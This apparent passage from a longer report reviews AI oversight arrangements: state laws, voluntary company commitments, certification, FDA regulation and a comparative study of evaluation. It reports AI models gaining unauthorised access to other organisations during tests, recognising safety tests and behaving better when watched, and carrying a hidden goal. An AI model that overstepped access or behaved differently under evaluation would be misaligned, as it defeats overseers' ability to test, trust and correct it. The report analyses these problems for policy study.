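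However, state officials mostly see what developers choose to write. SB 53 requires no outside audit and gives the state no general right to examine a model. Incident reports go to the Office of Emergency Services, which also handles earthquakes and wildfires and has little track record of evaluating AI.

The definition of a critical safety incident is also narrow. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury. An agent that breaks into another company's computers might therefore not count, unless it also deceived its developer in a way that materially increased the risk of a catastrophe.

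California cannot use SB 53 to block a release, but it sued OpenAI on November 16 over the Hugging Face attack. The suit alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times. The EU has taken no public action as forceful. But the lawsuit came after the harm and could take years.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents should help officials warn others while an incident is ongoing, if the new state office overseeing the law has staff who can understand the reports.

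Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect in January 2027. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large AI developers, beginning in 2028. Of the three states, only Illinois will require a regular outside check on what developers say about themselves. The audits' value will depend on who picks the auditors and how much those auditors can see, as it did with factory audits in Gujarat.

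### The White House accord and the Paris Call

Meta did not sign the EU's code of practice, but it joined the White House accord, along with Anthropic, Google, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. The six agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, as Reuters reported in December.

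The companies may hire their auditors a month before the standards exist. They will also choose and pay the auditors, so the auditors' independence is weak. The commitments are voluntary and give nobody the power to stop a model. Still, auditors with good access could find faults that a regulator, customer or court could act on. The auditors have not started yet, so it is too early to call the accord a failure.

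The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security contains fewer commitments that can be checked. Six countries and ten companies, including France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it on November 9, 2026. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not. The Next Web reported that the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common risk limits. A company could refuse all outside testing by saying that it was not appropriate. The alerts could be useful if signatories agree on what counts as serious, since the same attack might work against several companies.

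### Have AI companies kept their promises?

A company's own staff have the best access to its models and often the most expertise. They can also stop a release before it happens, which most regulators cannot. Rost reports that several developers have delayed or restricted models because of internal tests. But the people who set a company's rules can also change them, and they decide whether the company has met them.

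Companies have used that freedom. OpenAI's April 2025 framework allows it to relax some requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI has five competitors, and each independently has a 20% chance of doing so in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.8^5, or about 67%, so a seemingly firm promise could easily lapse. OpenAI has said it would relax its requirements only after publicly acknowledging the change and confirming that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

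In May 2025, shortly before releasing a new model, Anthropic revised its policy to narrow the range of insiders against whom it promised to protect its models. In February 2026 it dropped its commitment to halt training unilaterally if it could not guarantee adequate safeguards, and promised regular public risk reports instead. Outsiders may learn more from the reports than they did from the old policy, but the reports do not commit the company to halt training.

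In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on matters such as security testing and information sharing. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored the companies on what they had publicly disclosed. The average was just over 50%, and OpenAI scored highest with 83%. On protecting model parameters from theft, the average was only 17%. Eleven of the 16 companies got zero on this measure, so the other five averaged about 54%.

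These scores measure disclosure, so they could underestimate what companies did. A company has good reason not to describe its defences in detail to potential thieves. But if it shows nobody outside what it has done, outsiders have almost no way to tell whether it has kept a promise about security.

At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, companies promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in February 2025. Twenty companies eventually joined, and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that 12 of them (60%) had published one by March 2025. That is a respectable share for a voluntary promise, but publishing is the easiest part to keep because a company can do it without changing anything else. METR found no common threshold for what counts as a dangerous ability.

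Promises about resources seem to be harder to keep. In July 2023 OpenAI said it would give 20% of the computing power it had secured to a new team studying how to control very advanced AI. It dissolved the team less than a year later, and Fortune reported that the team had never received that much.

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows

A certifier usually examines a company's policies and records, interviews staff and returns each year for a smaller check. It therefore sees more than the company publishes on its website. But the company decides which parts of its business the certificate covers, and it hires and pays the certifier. The 2025 standard for certifiers should improve their expertise, though it is too new to judge.

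Anthropic announced its certification in January 2025. In 2026 the company disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations during tests. The standard does not include a test of whether a particular model can get out of its environment, so the disclosure does not mean that the certifier made a mistake. The certificate is most useful to a customer who wants to know that a supplier has assigned responsibility for its AI and keeps records, but it is a poor reason to trust a model with internet access.

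### Medical devices as a comparison

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does well on all five features, which shows that strong oversight of AI is possible where the task is narrow. Manufacturers generally have to give the FDA evidence before they can sell a device. They pay fees that help fund the review but cannot choose their reviewer. Rost counts more than 1,250 authorised devices that use AI, 76% of them in radiology.

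The FDA can require changes to a device, order a recall or withdraw permission to sell it. Recalls are common enough to show that this system works in practice. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee et al., 2025) linked 60 of 950 AI devices to 182 recalls. Makers start most recalls themselves, but they know the FDA could force one. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, so reviewers had presumably missed some faults that users soon found.

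Oversight weakens after a device goes on sale, when the FDA relies heavily on makers to report problems. Rost also notes that the agency had lost about 15% of its workforce to cuts and had not authorised any device based on generative AI. The FDA's record is therefore good evidence about software that looks for one disease in one kind of scan, but much weaker evidence about general-purpose models.

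The FDA can approve a device's future changes in advance. Rost suggests that AI developers' safety frameworks could work the same way, with a regulator involved in any change outside an agreed range. Anthropic and OpenAI could then have kept updating their frameworks, but could not have relaxed them on their own.

### Scoring what the texts cover

In 2026, one analyst scored 21 AI governance instruments, including laws, declarations and company policies, against 29 kinds of risk. An instrument scored 0 if it did not mention the risk, 1 if it only mentioned it, 2 if it had specific provisions for it, and 3 if it also had a means of enforcement. The average score across all 609 combinations of instrument and risk was 0.64.

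The analyst also grouped the risks into eight broad categories, which gives 168 combinations. Of these, 58% scored 0, 30% scored 1, 10% scored 2, and only about 2% (three or four combinations) scored 3.

The average is less alarming than it looks, because most instruments are not meant to cover every risk. If each of the 21 scored 3 on six risks and 0 on the other 23, the average would be only 6 × 3 / 29, or 0.62, yet every risk could have about four instruments with full enforcement. The 2% figure is more informative than the average because it shows that this did not happen.

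Anthropic's policy scored 2.3 on keeping AI under control, compared with 1.3 for the EU AI Act, but it scored only 0.3 on economic risks. Companies generally write most about risks they already test for and little about harms such as job losses. However, one person gave all the scores, and they are based on the texts, not their effects. The AI Act would have scored the same on August 1, 2026, when the AI Office could not fine anyone, as on August 2, when it could.

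### When a system can recognise a test

Rost compared how six arrangements work, using ideas from political theory. For each one, Rost asked whether:

- the people it binds could accept the reasons for its decisions;
- someone could hold those in charge to account;
- someone could correct or shut down the system;
- affected people could contest decisions;
- authority sat at the right level of government;
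- the arrangement could survive the failure of one part.

Each answer was "strong", "adequate", "strained" or "failing". Leaving out nuclear inspection, which Rost included as an analogy, the number of strained or failing answers out of six was:

| Arrangement | Strained or failing |
|---|---|
| Software for criminal sentencing in American courts | 3 |
| FDA regulation of medical AI | 1 |
| EU AI Act | 3 |
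| Britain's AI Security Institute | 4 |
| AI companies' voluntary commitments | 6 |

The British institute has considerable expertise and publishes much of its work, but it depends on companies to let it test their models and cannot block a release. Rost rated the institute "failing" on correction and the companies only "strained", because a company can fix its own model. Some ratings for voluntary commitments are now too harsh, since California can penalise a large developer that breaks its own published framework.

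Rost mainly argues that disclosure stops restoring oversight once a system can recognise when it is being evaluated. Courts could deal with a secret sentencing formula by making its owner reveal it, because a statistician could then understand it. But recent AI models can often detect a safety test (Rost puts their accuracy at close to 80%) and may behave differently when they do. Publishing more test results would then mislead overseers further.

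Suppose a model would take a forbidden action in 5% of ordinary tasks, but recognises 80% of tests and behaves perfectly in those. Its tests will show a rate of only 1%. An evaluator who knew the 80% figure could divide 1% by 0.2 to recover the 5%. But this works only if the model behaves the same way in unrecognised tests as in ordinary use, and evaluators seldom know either figure precisely.

The claim is convincing for tests that only ask a model questions and read the answers, but too strong if it means no kind of access can help. In Anthropic's experiment with a model that had a hidden goal, only the teams with deeper access found the goal. Evaluators can also check records of a model's ordinary use, where there is no test for it to recognise. Neither method is reliable enough to prove that a model is safe, and a model might learn to behave well whenever it suspects that someone is keeping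 records.

Rost also warns that the sample cannot separate the effect of capable systems from the effect of weak institutions. The FDA has regulated products since 1906, and the AI it supervises is mostly narrow software, while companies began making formal safety commitments in 2023 and apply them to the most capable models. The commitments might have done badly because the models are capable, because the commitments are voluntary, or both. The other four arrangements show no clear trend on their own. Rost devised the questions and was the only rater, and presents the results as hypotheses for others to test.

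A strong regulator examining a highly capable model would help separate the two explanations. The EU's AI Office now has the legal power to do this. If its experts had full access and still could not determine what the model would do outside a test, that would support Rost's view that the problem goes beyond weak institutions.
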